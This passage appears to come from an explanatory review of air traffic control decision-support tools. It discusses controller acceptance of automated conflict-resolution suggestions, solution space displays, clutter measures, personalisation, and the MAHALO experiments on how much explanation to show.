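The five experienced controllers then received suggestions that supposedly came from another controller in one session and from automation in the other. The researchers had prepared all the suggestions the same way, based on the controller's own style or a colleague's. Each controller received four suggestions, and together they accepted 19 of the 20. The rejected suggestion matched the controller's own style and was labelled as coming from automation. Because of technical problems, data on agreement and response times were available for only four controllers.

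With so few refusals, the experiment couldn't show whether the label affected acceptance. Two of the five said they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with. The controllers gave both sources similar trust ratings on a questionnaire. But when they compared the two directly, they leaned slightly towards the human, and on average felt the human's solutions were safer and more like their own.

None of the suggestions was wrong, so the experiment did not test how controllers respond after a mistake, when they are most likely to favour a person's advice over a machine's. In a review of earlier research, mostly on students, Westin found that people often expect more of a machine than of a person at first, but their trust in the machine falls further after a mistake and takes longer to recover. An experiment in which the machine and the person made the same mistakes would better test whether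 controllers are biased against automation.

### When the display hides the reason

The nine trainees compared two versions of the solution space diagram, which marks the headings and speeds that would lead an aircraft into a conflict. One version showed a ring of safe and unsafe headings at the aircraft's current speed. The other showed the full range of speeds, with unsafe combinations of heading and speed marked as triangles. Each trainee received two suggestions with each version, one in their own style and one in a colleague's.

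The nine trainees accepted 26 of the 36 suggestions, 13 with each display. They accepted 14 of the 18 in their own style and 12 of the 18 in a colleague's. Westin and colleagues say this replicates the MUFASA result, but the difference is only two suggestions. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, another paper on the same trainees, reports that the effect was not significant. Even if all 36 decisions were independent, each comparison would have a margin of error of about 29 percentage points. The results are therefore compatible both with conformance having no effect and with an effect as large as MUFASA's 18 points. The study could also have missed a large effect of the display.

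The trainees felt that the triangles helped them understand why the software suggested a solution, but they found the display with triangles more cluttered. Both versions showed which manoeuvres were safe, but neither showed why the software preferred one safe manoeuvre to another.

The display may also have changed what the trainees wanted to do. They tended to use more speed changes with the triangles, although three people accounted for most of the difference. The researchers had inferred each trainee's style from solutions made with the ring, so suggestions in the trainees' "own style" may no longer have matched their preferences. Any software that learns a controller's habits would have the same problem after a change of display.

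Inconsistency has the most support of the three explanations. Westin and colleagues conclude that it could explain the rejections in MUFASA, but also that the researchers may have defined a controller's style incorrectly.

### What the software doesn't know

In all these experiments, the software and the controller had nearly the same information. In real operations, controllers know many things that a conflict solver may not, so a suggestion that solves the conflict on the screen may be unsuitable for other reasons.

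*Understanding the Human Factors Limitations of Automated Conflict Resolution* (Surakitbanharn, Dao and colleagues, 2021) gives several specific examples from Southern California's approach control. The researchers met one senior controller three times in February 2014, once while watching live traffic. One person's account can't show how common such problems are, and approach work differs from en-route control.

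At Gillespie Field, near San Diego, aircraft departing to the northwest fly head-on towards arrivals using a satellite-guided approach to runway 17. Turning the departures west would avoid the arrivals, but the military controls that airspace and the turn requires extra coordination, so departures can wait 20 minutes on the ground. Software that treated the airspace to the west as empty would suggest a turn that a controller couldn't issue without that coordination. A controller there also knew where local agencies were likely to impose temporary flight restrictions.

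Other examples concerned how airlines and crews behave. Aircraft from one airline tended to keep their speed up on approach, so controllers planned spacing to allow for it. Two cargo aircraft from different cities tried to land close together, perhaps so that ground crews and delivery trucks wouldn't have to wait. A suggestion that delayed one of them might save distance but still be unwelcome. Surakitbanharn and colleagues also suggest that cargo crews may accept a route closer to a storm than passenger crews would, so a pilot may refuse the shortest safe route.

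Pilots can't always comply with an instruction. If the leading aircraft in a line of arrivals slows down too early, the controller may have to take the next aircraft out of the line, even though that crew did nothing wrong. A controller who expects this may leave more space than the software suggests.

The order of arrivals can matter more to a controller than the quickest solution for one pair of aircraft. Aircraft leave turbulence behind them, so the spacing rules that Surakitbanharn and colleagues list require 6 miles for a light aircraft behind a heavy one, 4 for a heavy behind a heavy, and 3 for anything behind a light one. Two heavy and two light aircraft landing alternately, with a heavy one first, need 6 + 3 + 6 = 15 miles. With both light aircraft in front, they need 3 + 3 + 4 = 10. If the aircraft arrived in the alternating order, software that landed them first come, first served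 would use 5 more miles than necessary, and a controller trying to fit in more arrivals would have good reason to reject its suggestion.

En-route controllers reject workable suggestions for similar reasons. A suggestion may break an agreement with the next sector, or the controller may prefer a solution that gives a flight a more direct route.

Some suggestions look wrong to a controller. Software might find that a small speed change uses the least fuel, but en-route controllers rarely use speed to solve conflicts, partly because airliners at high altitude have little room to speed up or slow down. A controller may also prefer to put two aircraft on visibly diverging courses, because these are easier to monitor than courses that the software predicts will stay just far enough apart. Refusing an unfamiliar manoeuvre can be sensible if the controller would find it harder to notice it going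 wrong.

### Suggestions learned from controllers

One proposed remedy is software that learns from controllers' past decisions. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (*Aerospace*, 2025) covers 16 papers from 2015 to 2024. Some programs learn from recorded examples, such as which aircraft a controller turned in a given traffic situation. Others learn by trial and error, using a reward signal that favors solving the conflict as the controller would.

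The software can learn from one person or from a group. In an experiment with 12 novices, models of individuals predicted decisions better than a general model did, especially for people who were consistent. But a model of one person needs a lot of data. Guleria and colleagues recorded more than 570 conflicts from two controllers, and their models could predict only turns. Many controllers prefer to change an aircraft's level, so a useful model would need even more data.

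Group models need less data from each person, but they can mix incompatible habits. If half the controllers turn B left by 15 degrees and half turn it right by 15, a model that averaged their decisions would leave B flying straight at A. A better model would pick one of the two turns, which would suit only half the group.

There is only limited evidence for the survey's conclusion that personalisation tends to make controllers accept more suggestions. It comes mainly from MUFASA, the study of nine trainees, the MAHALO project, where the effects varied between scenarios, and Guleria and colleagues' comparison of two controllers. In that comparison, a highly consistent controller accepted another person's solution only if it looked identical to their own. The other, who had less radar experience, was more open to alternatives. Personalisation may therefore matter more to experienced controllers,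 although the five in the Swedish study accepted almost every suggestion.

Higher acceptance isn't necessarily an improvement. Westin warns that a personalised system can gain people's trust regardless of how well it performs. Software that copies a controller will also copy their mistakes, and it will rarely show them a better solution than their own. The controllers at Shannon answered a second faster when the solution was their own. They may have understood it more quickly or checked it less, but the experiment can't show which because all the suggestions were safe.

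Personal styles can also make teamwork harder. The radar controller and the associate need to anticipate each other's decisions, and a colleague who takes over the sector needs to understand the plan. Control centres therefore train people to work in similar ways, and software that reinforced each person's habits would work against that training. It would also be harder to regulate, because it would need repeated safety checks if it kept learning from its user.

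Guleria and colleagues tried a compromise between familiar and efficient solutions. Their software gives each candidate one score for conformance and another for efficiency, and then combines them:

overall score = *w* × conformance + (1 − *w*) × efficiency,

where *w*, between 0 and 1, sets how much familiarity counts. With *w* at 0.5, a controller's usual solution might score 1.0 for conformance and 0.6 for efficiency, or 0.8 overall. A slightly different turn that scored 0.8 and 0.9 would get 0.85, and the software would suggest it instead. In their tests, controllers liked the fully conformal suggestions best, closely followed by the compromise. They accepted the most efficient solutions less often. The compromise therefore gave up little acceptance, but somebody still has to decide how much extra flying a familiar solution is worth.

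Westin and colleagues suggest that a new tool should begin by imitating the controller and gradually offer more efficient solutions as trust grows, almost like an instructor. They did not test this hypothesis. Controllers who have learned to accept suggestions quickly because the suggestions match their own ideas may keep doing so after the software begins to suggest something else. They should at least know when the change happens.

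Personalisation has the least downside when the alternatives are equally good. B misses A by the same distance whether it turns 15 degrees left or right, so if both paths are otherwise clear, the software could offer whichever turn the controller usually prefers. Or it could show both, as many of the controllers in Malmö wanted. Then it wouldn't need a record of anyone's habits, and controllers could choose differently from one day to the next.

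## What a controller needs to see before deciding

If software offers two turns for aircraft B, the controller has to see where each would take the aircraft before choosing one. The same is true of a single suggestion, because a controller can't judge "Turn B left 15 degrees" from the words alone, even though it is a complete instruction.

The controller has six questions to answer before issuing it. (Headings run clockwise from north, which is 360, so a northbound aircraft that turns left by 15 degrees flies heading 345.)

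| Question | What can answer it on the screen | Answer in the crossing encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Which aircraft should move? | A highlighted label | B |
| What should it do? | A line along the new heading | Turn left to heading 345 |
| How far apart will the aircraft pass? | A distance, or a mark at the closest point of approach | 7.4 miles, in about four and a half minutes |
| Which other aircraft matter? | Circles around them, or the headings they block | Any aircraft near B's new path |
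| How long will the suggestion work? | A countdown | B has to start turning within 1 minute 36 seconds |
| What follows? | The rest of the route, and a flag if the next sector has to agree | B returns to its route after passing A |

On an ordinary radar screen, controllers can see A and B and, with practice, judge whether the two will pass safely. But they can't see the countdown, because it depends on a calculation that nobody does by eye.

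Information density is how much the display shows at once about a suggestion and the traffic around it. Answering all six questions for every aircraft would obscure the radar picture, so designers must choose what to show permanently and what to show on request. The European plan in eATM Portal's *Enhanced ATC System Support to the Tactical Controller* does both. The screen marks free and occupied levels, and controllers can test a "what-if" flight path for conflicts before they issue it.

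### How the solution space diagram works

The solution space diagram that the Swedish trainees used shows which headings and speeds are unsafe for one aircraft, so controllers can use it to answer the questions about separation and other traffic. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) traces the idea to robotics, where engineers use it to steer machines around moving obstacles.

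Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, construct the diagram from the movement of one aircraft relative to another. Imagine a circle with a radius of 5 miles around A, and two straight lines from B that just touch its edges. If B's movement relative to A points between those lines, B will enter the circle. Each line touches the circle at a right angle to its radius, so the angle between that line and the direct line from B to A is

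angle = arcsin(5 ÷ *d*),

where *d* is the distance between the aircraft. At 56.6 miles the angle is 5.07 degrees. The equation for closest approach that Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution Space Path Planning*, use leads to the same limit. It gives the miss distance as *d* multiplied by the sine of the angle between the relative movement and the direct line, and this falls below 5 miles whenever the angle is smaller than arcsin(5/*d*).

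A controller gives B a heading and a speed, not a velocity relative to A, so the software adds A's velocity to every velocity in the forbidden zone. This moves the zone without changing its shape. The software then removes the speeds that B can't fly.

A round chart shows the result, with B at the centre and north at the top. Direction from the centre represents heading, and distance from the centre represents speed. B's velocity is a dot 480 knots above the centre, and A's is a dot 480 knots to the right of the centre. The forbidden triangle has its tip at A's dot and opens towards the upper left, about 5 degrees either side of its middle line. That line passes through B's dot because B is on course to hit A.

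Any clearance that moves the dot out of the triangle solves the conflict. At 480 knots, the triangle covers headings from about 350 to 010. This 20-degree arc is twice as wide as the angle at the triangle's tip because turning B by 10 degrees changes its direction relative to A by only 5. If B stays on its heading, the triangle covers speeds from about 402 to 573 knots. No airliner at cruising height can slow down or speed up enough to leave that range, so the controller can see at a glance that a speed change won't be enough.

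The triangle widens as the aircraft approach each other, so a later turn has to be larger. After three minutes the angle has grown from about 5 degrees to 12.8. A designer could also add a margin by using a circle of 7 miles instead of 5. The diagram would then block turns of up to 14 degrees at the start, and the suggested 15-degree turn would only just be clear.

Now suppose a third jet, C, is at the same level, 40 miles east and 31 miles north of B, flying west at 480 knots. It will pass about 6 miles from B and 9 miles from A, so the conflict probe flags neither pair. But C adds a second triangle to B's diagram, covering headings from about 003 to 026. If B turned right by 15 degrees to avoid A, it would pass within half a mile of C four minutes later. Together the triangles block all headings from 350 to 026, so B can turn left by 15 degrees or right by 30.

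These triangles are drawn as if A and C will keep their present headings and speeds. If A is about to turn at a waypoint, the diagram may show a safe heading as blocked or a dangerous one as open, unless the software also uses A's planned route. Designers also have to limit how far ahead the software checks for conflicts, since almost any heading eventually leads to a conflict with another aircraft. Borst and colleagues give five minutes as a general figure, or about 40 miles of flight for a medium-sized airliner.

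### Matching triangles to aircraft

The controller also needs to know which aircraft causes each triangle. A trained person can work this out from the triangle's shape, since it opens roughly towards the aircraft, is wider when the aircraft is closer, and has its tip at the aircraft's velocity. This becomes difficult with ten aircraft at one level, because the triangles overlap.

Borst and colleagues tried highlighting the matches. Clicking on a triangle highlighted its aircraft on the radar screen, and moving the mouse over an aircraft highlighted its triangle. Sixteen students and staff members at Delft took part, none of them professional controllers, and half had the highlighting. The study mainly tested whether the highlighting helped them spot faulty position data, but the records of their clicks also show how people use a display that reveals information on request.

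The researchers expected people with highlighting to open fewer diagrams, because they could find the relevant aircraft sooner. In three of the four traffic conditions the groups didn't differ significantly, and in the fourth the group with highlighting opened more. They mostly moved the mouse from aircraft to aircraft, although starting with the triangles nearest the suggested heading would have been quicker. Only three of the eight discovered the quicker method, which the researchers had deliberately not taught. Keeping information off the screen until someone asks for it reduces clutter, but people may use the time they save to look around. Professionals with proper training might search more efficiently.

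Other displays draw the available options differently. Zou and colleagues compare three:

| Display | What it marks as unsafe | What the controller chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Solution space diagram | Headings and speeds | A new heading, speed or both |
| Highly Interactive Problem Solver | Places along the flight path where a conflict would happen | A new heading, speed or both |
| Travel space representation | Places where a turning point would lead to a conflict | One turning point, after which the aircraft returns to its route |

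Only the travel space representation includes the return to the route, so the controller can also see what follows. However, it gives the controller less freedom because it allows only one turning point at a time.

Maastricht has used a display of this kind, the Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display (LORD), since March 2024. It shows controllers which actions are safe and leaves the choice to them. According to TU Delft (2024), whose researchers developed the underlying idea, the earlier software identified possible conflicts but did not help resolve them. The university says LORD makes decisions faster and more intuitive but gives no measurements. Still, daily use at a busy centre is better evidence that controllers can accept such a display than a short trial would be.

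### How researchers measure density and clutter

The simplest measure of clutter is the share of the screen that symbols and windows cover. *Human collective visualization transparency* (2020) applied it to displays for supervising robot swarms. One type of pop-up window covered 32,922 pixels, or 1.6% of the screen. The researchers also calculated local clutter, which is the share covered near the item of interest. They found no correlation between local clutter and how accurately people answered questions about the situation. But they hadn't recorded where the windows were, so they had to assume the greatest possible coverage, which sometimes came to more than 100%. With such a rough measure, they could easily have missed a real effect.

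Coverage also doesn't measure what a window hides. A small window over an aircraft's label does more harm than a large one over empty airspace. *Information Complexity in Air Traffic Control Displays*, an FAA report (Xing, 2007), defines clutter as the masking of a target by items on top of it or right beside it. This masking makes text slower to read and targets easier to miss.

Xing treats clutter as one part of a display's complexity. Complexity depends on how many items there are, how varied they are and how they relate to each other. Each of these can cause trouble at three stages, when the controller sees the display, thinks about it or acts on it, which gives nine measures. More aircraft labels increase the number of items, extra colours increase the variety, and triangles that the controller has to match to aircraft add relations. People can take in many shapes at once but hold only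 a few items in working memory, so a controller could see a solution space diagram easily and still find it hard to use.

Xing wanted measures that would predict performance and work for any display, but the report's trial case was the PowerPoint interface. A year later, Xing turned to questionnaires, partly because the earlier measures required specialist knowledge (*Designing Questionnaires for Controlling and Managing Information Complexity in Visual Displays*, 2008).

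Computers can also estimate clutter from an image, for instance by counting edges or calculating how hard it would be to add a symbol that reliably catches the eye. Semizer, Gopu and Weiss (2026), in *Visual clutter*, note that most mathematical models capture different aspects of clutter, and researchers also use people's own judgements. These judgements can differ from computer measures. Xing describes an experiment with three images whose pixels ranged from orderly to random. A computer measure rated the most random image as the most complex, but people chose the middle one because it had more distinct features.

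A more practical test of clutter is to have people search for something on the display. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a quantitative measurement on visual clutter in see through display*, showed 60 pilots flight videos with 12 levels of clutter, combining four symbol sizes with three levels of scene complexity. The pilots searched for items while an eye tracker followed their gaze. A similar test for controllers could measure how long they take to find C after reading a suggestion about B. That time matters more than the percentage of the screen that the symbols cover.

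Few experiments have directly examined clutter in controllers' displays. *Partitioning Complexity in Air Traffic Management Task* reports two that separated the complexity of the traffic, the organisation and the display. Designers use colour coding to make complex traffic easier to handle, but it could add complexity itself. The Swedish trainees found the triangles cluttered but helpful, so removing everything that people call clutter can remove useful information. None of these experiments establishes a limit on clutter, such as the number of triangles at which controllers start to make worse decisions.

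A crowded diagram may also accurately show crowded airspace. *Empirical exploration of air traffic and human dynamics in terminal airspaces* (2017) uses the relative size of the remaining solution space to estimate how complex traffic seems to controllers. As a simplified example, suppose B can turn up to 60 degrees either way at its present speed. A alone blocks about 17% of those headings, and A and C together block 30%. Hiding C's triangle would tidy the screen without giving B any more room to turn.

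### The crossing encounter at three densities

With C in the picture, the same suggestion might appear in three ways:

| What the screen shows | What the controller can see directly | What the controller still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| A line from B along heading 345 | Which aircraft turns, and which way | Whether the turn clears A and C, how long it will work, and how B gets back |
| The line and the diagram | That 345 is clear of both aircraft, and that a right turn would have to be 30 degrees | The distance in miles, the time left and the return |
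| The line, the diagram and text | The distance, the time left and the return as well | Anything the software doesn't know, such as a request from the next sector |

The text might read: "B left 15°, heading 345. Passes 7 miles behind A. Right turn blocked by C. Approve within 1 minute. Rejoin route after passing A." The one-minute limit leaves the pilot about half a minute to respond before a 15° turn is no longer enough.

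Those 24 words take about six seconds to read at an ordinary speed of four words a second. In the earlier calculation, controllers who issued 46% of suggestions saved time only if they judged each one within about nine seconds. Reading the text would take two-thirds of that time, before they had looked at the traffic. The text's first sentence repeats what the line shows, and its third repeats the diagram. Cutting both would leave 14 words, which take less than four seconds to read.

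The line alone may be enough for a controller who has watched both aircraft for several minutes and was about to turn B left anyway. A controller who has just finished a telephone call needs the diagram to notice C. The text is most useful for the time limit and the return to the route, which neither drawing shows. This is a reason to keep the line and countdown always visible and the rest a click away, though even one extra click may be too much in heavy traffic. This reasoning is based on working through one encounter rather than on a trial.

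### A planner that searches the same space

Software usually works out a suggestion by one method, and the display uses another to show whether the suggestion is safe. Zou and colleagues instead designed their July 2026 planner to search the kind of solution space that controllers can see.

The planner lays a grid over the sector. From the aircraft's position, it marks every grid point the aircraft can reach in a straight line without a conflict. It leaves out points that would require a turn of more than 60 degrees, lie within 10 miles or delay the flight by more than five minutes. Then it picks the point with the shortest total flying time, counting the time to reach that point and the time for a direct flight from there to the exit. It draws a new solution space from that point and repeats the process until it reaches the exit. The test used at most five turning points.

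Zou and colleagues tested a route planner in a simulated Maastricht sector above the Netherlands, with 2 to 20 aircraft at one level and 100 random scenarios for each number of aircraft. The planner handled one aircraft at a time and treated the routes it had already planned as fixed. They compared three ways of detecting conflicts. With the most accurate, which calculated the distance between aircraft, the planner found a conflict-free route for 99.67% of aircraft. With a faster method, which drew the zones where conflicts would happen, it found one for 98.52%. With the third, which compared the times at which aircraft would occupy each grid square, it found one for 91.58%.

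Using zones lowers the planner's success rate by about one percentage point, but each zone belongs to a particular aircraft, so the display can show the controller which aircraft is in the way. The other two methods establish only that a point is out of reach. The researchers still had to hide the red squares that marked unreachable points, because they cluttered the screen.

With zones, the faster version of the planner took 3.69 milliseconds on average to find a route. People need at least 100 milliseconds to respond to what they see, so the software could redraw a route as the controller drags a turning point across the screen. The what-if function the controllers in Malmö asked for would then feel immediate. A more exhaustive version on a finer grid generally took more than a second.

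However, the planner can find routes that the controller can't fully check on the display. When Zou and colleagues allowed only one turning point, as the travel space representation does, the success rate fell considerably in heavy traffic. The planner needs several turns in those conditions, and each turn after the first depends on the solution space at a point the aircraft hasn't reached yet. A controller looking at B's present diagram could check the first turn but not the third. The display would have to let the controller step along the route and see the options at each point, which takes time.

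Searching for the least delay also tends to produce routes close to the minimum separation, like the 10.1-degree turn for B that barely keeps it 5 miles from A. An optional setting that gives more weight to the distance between aircraft and less to delay increased separation in light traffic. The planner doesn't account for level changes, speed changes or the time an aircraft takes to turn. Zou and colleagues haven't yet tested whether controllers understand its routes better than other planners' routes.

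### Mallard's minimal display

Kent and colleagues propose a working display for Agent Mallard, the experimental program for airspace with fixed parallel routes. It would show each aircraft's planned path, marks where the software is likely to issue clearances, clearances ready for approval, and conflict alerts with suggested solutions. It would show the reasons for Mallard's planned actions only if the controller asks.

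The reasons are in a separate set of views, meant mainly for training and reviewing exercises. One lists the steps in an aircraft's plan and the conditions that start and end each step. Another links each conflict to the strategy Mallard chose and the changes it made. Users can move along a timeline to watch a conflict develop. In one example, the software picks out two aircraft that will come too close in about 13 minutes. The radar view shows their positions from above, and a panel underneath shows one descending through the other's level.

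These explanations are easy to produce because of how Mallard chooses a strategy. It sorts conflicts into 36 types according to whether the aircraft are level, climbing or descending, how their paths meet and which is faster. The crossing encounter would count as two level aircraft on crossing paths at similar speeds. Each type has a ranked list of strategies, and Mallard tries them in order until one leads to a safe plan for the whole sector. The record therefore shows which strategies it tried and which aircraft caused the rejected ones to fail.

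The Mallard software can't show that its chosen strategy is the best, because it stops searching once it finds a safe plan. A controller who asks "why not turn aircraft A instead?" might learn only that Mallard never tried it. A good display would distinguish options that Mallard rejected as unsafe from options it didn't examine, since the controller might reasonably prefer an unexamined one.

Active British controllers and instructors who walked through example scenarios with the developers found that Mallard's logic broadly matched familiar ways of working. Kent and colleagues have built prototypes of both kinds of display but haven't tested them with controllers. Their open questions include how much information to show at once in operational use and how a controller should override a suggestion.

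A minimal display suits routine decisions. But if it shows reasons only on request, controllers have to know when to ask, and a bad suggestion may look as sound as a good one. For example, B's line to heading 015 would look as safe as its line to 345 unless something on the screen drew attention to C.

### What controllers made of Hawk's and Falcon's plans

In November 2026, Procter and colleagues reported how controllers reacted to displays that pick out the relevant traffic. The controllers thought aloud while watching two automated systems, the rule-based Hawk and the optimising Falcon, control a simulated sector. Procter and colleagues describe the findings as preliminary and don't report how many controllers took part. The sessions show how the controllers reasoned, but not how much the displays helped, because the study didn't compare them with an ordinary radar screen.

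The researchers chose what to show after talking with controllers. A box marked the aircraft in question, coloured circles marked the other aircraft that had affected the program's decision, and a list in the corner showed recent clearances. With Falcon, lines also showed the planned paths. Hawk plans no further than its next clearance, so the controllers had to infer what it would do later from what it had already done.

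A circle also means something different in each program. Hawk circles any aircraft that risks losing separation with the one in question. Falcon finds the most efficient path for an aircraft entering the sector and identifies which others it affects. It then adds the aircraft that affect those, and so on, and plans for the whole group together. Falcon might therefore circle an aircraft that will never come near the entering one, because it limits what another aircraft in the group can do. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which also covers Project Bluebird's programs, recommends checking separately what each program treats as relevant. Controllers who move from one program to another would need to relearn what the circles mean.

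Hawk's circles let controllers find a specific fault. The program had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it, but the difference was only 12 knots. One controller said the marked aircraft "was never really relevant traffic". At 12 knots, the faster aircraft gains a mile every five minutes, so Hawk was too cautious. Without the circle, the controllers would have seen an unnecessary clearance and had to guess the reason.

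Hawk's decisions were generally easy to follow, but the display didn't explain all of them. The controllers couldn't understand why Hawk kept one aircraft on an assigned heading when it could have returned to its own route, and they called this "over controlling". The circles showed which traffic Hawk had considered, but not why it hadn't given the next clearance.

A controller can answer more of the six questions with Falcon, because it shows what will happen to each aircraft later. The controllers saw this benefit but found Falcon's behaviour harder to interpret. One said of its display that "it is a lot to interpret", but saw "pluses and minuses to both" programs. The difficulty may come from the number of lines on the screen or from the way Falcon makes decisions. If it changes four flights at once to save time overall, a controller can't explain any one change by looking at a single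 pair of aircraft, and if three of the plans were hidden, the fourth would look arbitrary. Procter and colleagues call for displays that better match the complexity of each program.

Understanding a program didn't necessarily make controllers trust it. They judged both programs by the standards of good controlling and often found them lacking, even when the traffic was safe. One controller said they became more negative each time a program failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. The display had made the fault easier to see, and the controller began to look for it.

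## Whether more explanation leads to better decisions

Designers often assume that controllers who can see the reasons for a suggestion will understand it better, trust it more and accept it more often. The MAHALO researchers began with this assumption, according to CORDIS's official summary of the project, *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*.

The rival hypothesis is that more explanation could slow controllers down and make them refuse suggestions they would otherwise have accepted. Controllers already have to compare each suggestion with their own plan. Explanations take time to read, give controllers more to compare, and could show them where they disagree with the software.

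The hypotheses could each be right for different suggestions. In the crossing encounter, a controller who was planning to turn A has more reason to ask why the software chose B than one who was already planning to turn B. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, therefore expected explanations to matter most when the software does something the controller wouldn't have done.

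### How MAHALO tested the two hypotheses

MAHALO varied both the amount of detail on the screen and how closely the suggestions matched the controller's own solutions. Thirty-four controllers took part in Italy and Sweden. Westin and colleagues excluded two because of faulty data, which left 18 Italians with an average of 21 years' experience and 14 Swedes with an average of 16.5.

In the first session, each controller solved 36 conflicts without suggestions, made up of six different conflicts that were each repeated six times in disguise. The controllers in Italy returned six weeks later, and those in Sweden four weeks later. This time, software handled routine work such as accepting flights and handing them over, and suggested a turn when it detected a conflict.

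The suggestions came from three sources. Personal suggestions followed the controller's own habits, and group suggestions followed the pooled habits of all the controllers. Optimised suggestions came from software designed to keep the aircraft apart with the smallest possible detour, without using any controller's solutions.

The screen showed each suggestion at one of three levels of detail:

| Level | What the controller saw |
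|---|---|
| Low | A line along the suggested heading |
| Medium | The line and a solution space diagram |
| High | The line, the diagram and a text explanation that included the separation the software was aiming for |

Every controller worked with all nine combinations of source and detail, once for each of two conflicts. The aircraft converged at 68 degrees in one conflict and at 134 degrees in the other.

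The researchers recorded how far the controller changed the suggestion, how long the controller took to respond, and by how many miles the final separation differed from the suggested one. After each response, the simulation paused while the controller rated their agreement, their understanding and how closely the suggestion matched their own solution. The controller also rated their workload at the end of the run.

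### What more detail did

Westin and colleagues found no significant main effect of detail, meaning no consistent effect across the three kinds of suggestion. If anything, controllers responded slightly worse to more detailed suggestions. But they didn't take significantly longer to respond, so the results don't clearly support the rival hypothesis either.

The experiment could easily have missed an effect of added detail, because the controllers already understood most suggestions. In Sweden, the middle half of the understanding ratings for personal suggestions ran from 5 to 6 out of 6, even when the screen showed only a line. Everyone also saw each conflict nine times, so they may have needed less explanation as the session went on. For acceptance, understanding and similarity, the main statistical test compared all nine combinations at once and couldn't isolate the effect of detail.

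Because averages might hide a pattern, the researchers then split the controllers at each site into two halves by how close their usual separation was to the one the optimised suggestion aimed for. With more detail, controllers in the closer half generally responded as well as before or better. Those in the farther half tended to respond worse, giving lower ratings and making larger changes to the suggestion.

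The crossing encounter shows how this could happen. Suppose one controller usually leaves about 7 miles between aircraft and another leaves about 10. When the display shows only a line for B's suggested 15-degree left turn, both accept it. When text adds that B will pass 7 miles from A, the first controller confirms that the spacing is sufficient and still accepts the turn, but the second increases it to 20 degrees to get 9.8 miles. Both controllers are better informed, but the share of suggestions accepted unchanged has fallen from 100% to 50%.

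In the 134-degree conflict in Italy, with the highest level of detail, the median change to the separation was zero in the closer half and 2.57 miles in the farther half. In Sweden, the medians were 1.05 and 3.24 miles.

This pattern is suggestive, but the evidence for it is weak. The design allowed 84 comparisons between the two halves (seven measures, two sites, two conflicts and three levels of detail), and 11 were significant. Chance alone would produce about four if the researchers made all 84 comparisons. Six of the 11 were at the highest level of detail, and all six favoured the closer half. Four were at the lowest level, and one of those favoured the farther half. The explanation predicts that the gap between the halves grows as detail is added, but the researchers didn't report a test of this.

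The solution space diagram may also have affected acceptance by making suggestions easier to change. Cocchioni and colleagues note that controllers could use it to work out their own solutions and adjust the software's. Some may therefore have changed more suggestions without disagreeing more.

### Why the Italian and Swedish results differed

The source of the suggestion had clearer effects than the level of detail, but they varied between sites and conflicts:

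| Site and conflict | Which suggestions controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Optimised, over personal and group |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No overall favourite |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Personal and optimised, over group |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | Personal and group, over optimised |

In the second row, agreement with group suggestions rose as the researchers added detail, while agreement with personal and optimised suggestions fell.

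The optimised suggestions at the two sites were very different, so the results don't show that Italian controllers like optimised solutions and Swedish controllers don't. In Italy, the target separation was 6.6 miles in one conflict and 7.7 in the other, and the suggestions appeared about 20 seconds into the run. In Sweden, the targets were 10.7 and 10.5 miles, and the suggestions appeared after 96 to 114 seconds. These differences arose because the researchers had given the software different options for separation and timing at each site. The Swedish targets were more than twice the legal minimum, and many controllers reduced the separation.

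The group suggestions differed too. The Italian version learned from 720 solutions, all from Italy. The Swedish version learned from 1,296, including the same 720, so more than half of its examples of "group" behaviour came from Italy. This may help explain why Swedish controllers disliked the group suggestions in one conflict, though they liked them in the other.

The personal suggestions had a more basic problem in the 68-degree conflict in Italy, where they evidently didn't capture what the controllers wanted to do that day. With only a line on the screen, controllers rated them as less like their own solutions than the optimised suggestions were.

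The researchers had planned to train a separate neural network for each controller. It would take images of the solution space diagram as input and output one of 16 ranges of turn, most of them five degrees wide. But each controller had solved each conflict only six times, so most of the 16 ranges would have had no examples. Most controllers also varied which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much separation they left.

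Six examples reveal little about which solution a controller prefers. Suppose a controller uses a favourite solution half the time and each of two alternatives a quarter of the time. In six attempts, there is only a 58% chance that the controller will use the favourite more often than either alternative. The networks performed too poorly to use, so the researchers looked for consistent patterns in each controller's solutions and built the personal suggestions from those patterns.

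This limits what MAHALO can show about how explanation and personal style interact. A fair test would need some suggestions that reliably match the controller's preferences and others that reliably don't.

### Is an informed decision a better goal than acceptance?

Westin and colleagues conclude that explanations should help controllers make an informed decision about whether a suggestion suits the situation, even if controllers accept fewer suggestions as a result. This is sound because a good explanation should lead people to accept more good suggestions and fewer bad ones, so its effect on overall acceptance depends on how many of the suggestions are good.

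For example, an explanation might lead controllers to accept 90% of sound suggestions instead of 80%, and 10% of unsound ones instead of 50%. If 90% of suggestions are sound, overall acceptance rises from 77% to 82%. If only half are sound, it falls from 65% to 50%. The explanation is equally useful in both cases, but a designer who looked only at overall acceptance would keep it in the first case and remove it in the second.

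MAHALO didn't show that more detail produced better decisions. The researchers planted no faulty suggestions, so they couldn't measure whether controllers became better at finding faults. Changing a suggestion can make it better or worse. A Swedish controller who cut a planned separation from 10.5 miles to 7.5 probably saved some flying and still left a reasonable margin. A controller who increased a separation from 7 miles to 10 would make the flight longer, perhaps for a good reason or out of habit.

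The understanding ratings are inconclusive because people can feel that they understand a suggestion and still be wrong about it. A stronger test would be for researchers to ask controllers how close the aircraft will come, which other aircraft limits the turn, or what the software would do if that aircraft weren't there, and then check whether those given more detail answered better.

Cocchioni and colleagues, who worked on the same project, go further and argue that the best combination is personalised suggestions with little explanation. They say a controller doesn't need to understand software that is doing the right thing. But the controller still needs some way to know that it is, and a familiar-looking suggestion isn't necessarily safe. Their argument also relies on personalised suggestions that didn't consistently match the controllers' preferences.

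They make a better case for a limited explanation when time is short. They suggest that controllers may then need only the resulting separation, because it shows the effect of a suggestion without the software's reasoning. But this detail may also have prompted controllers in MAHALO to make changes, so a display that includes it should make editing easy.

### Plain solutions in two other European projects

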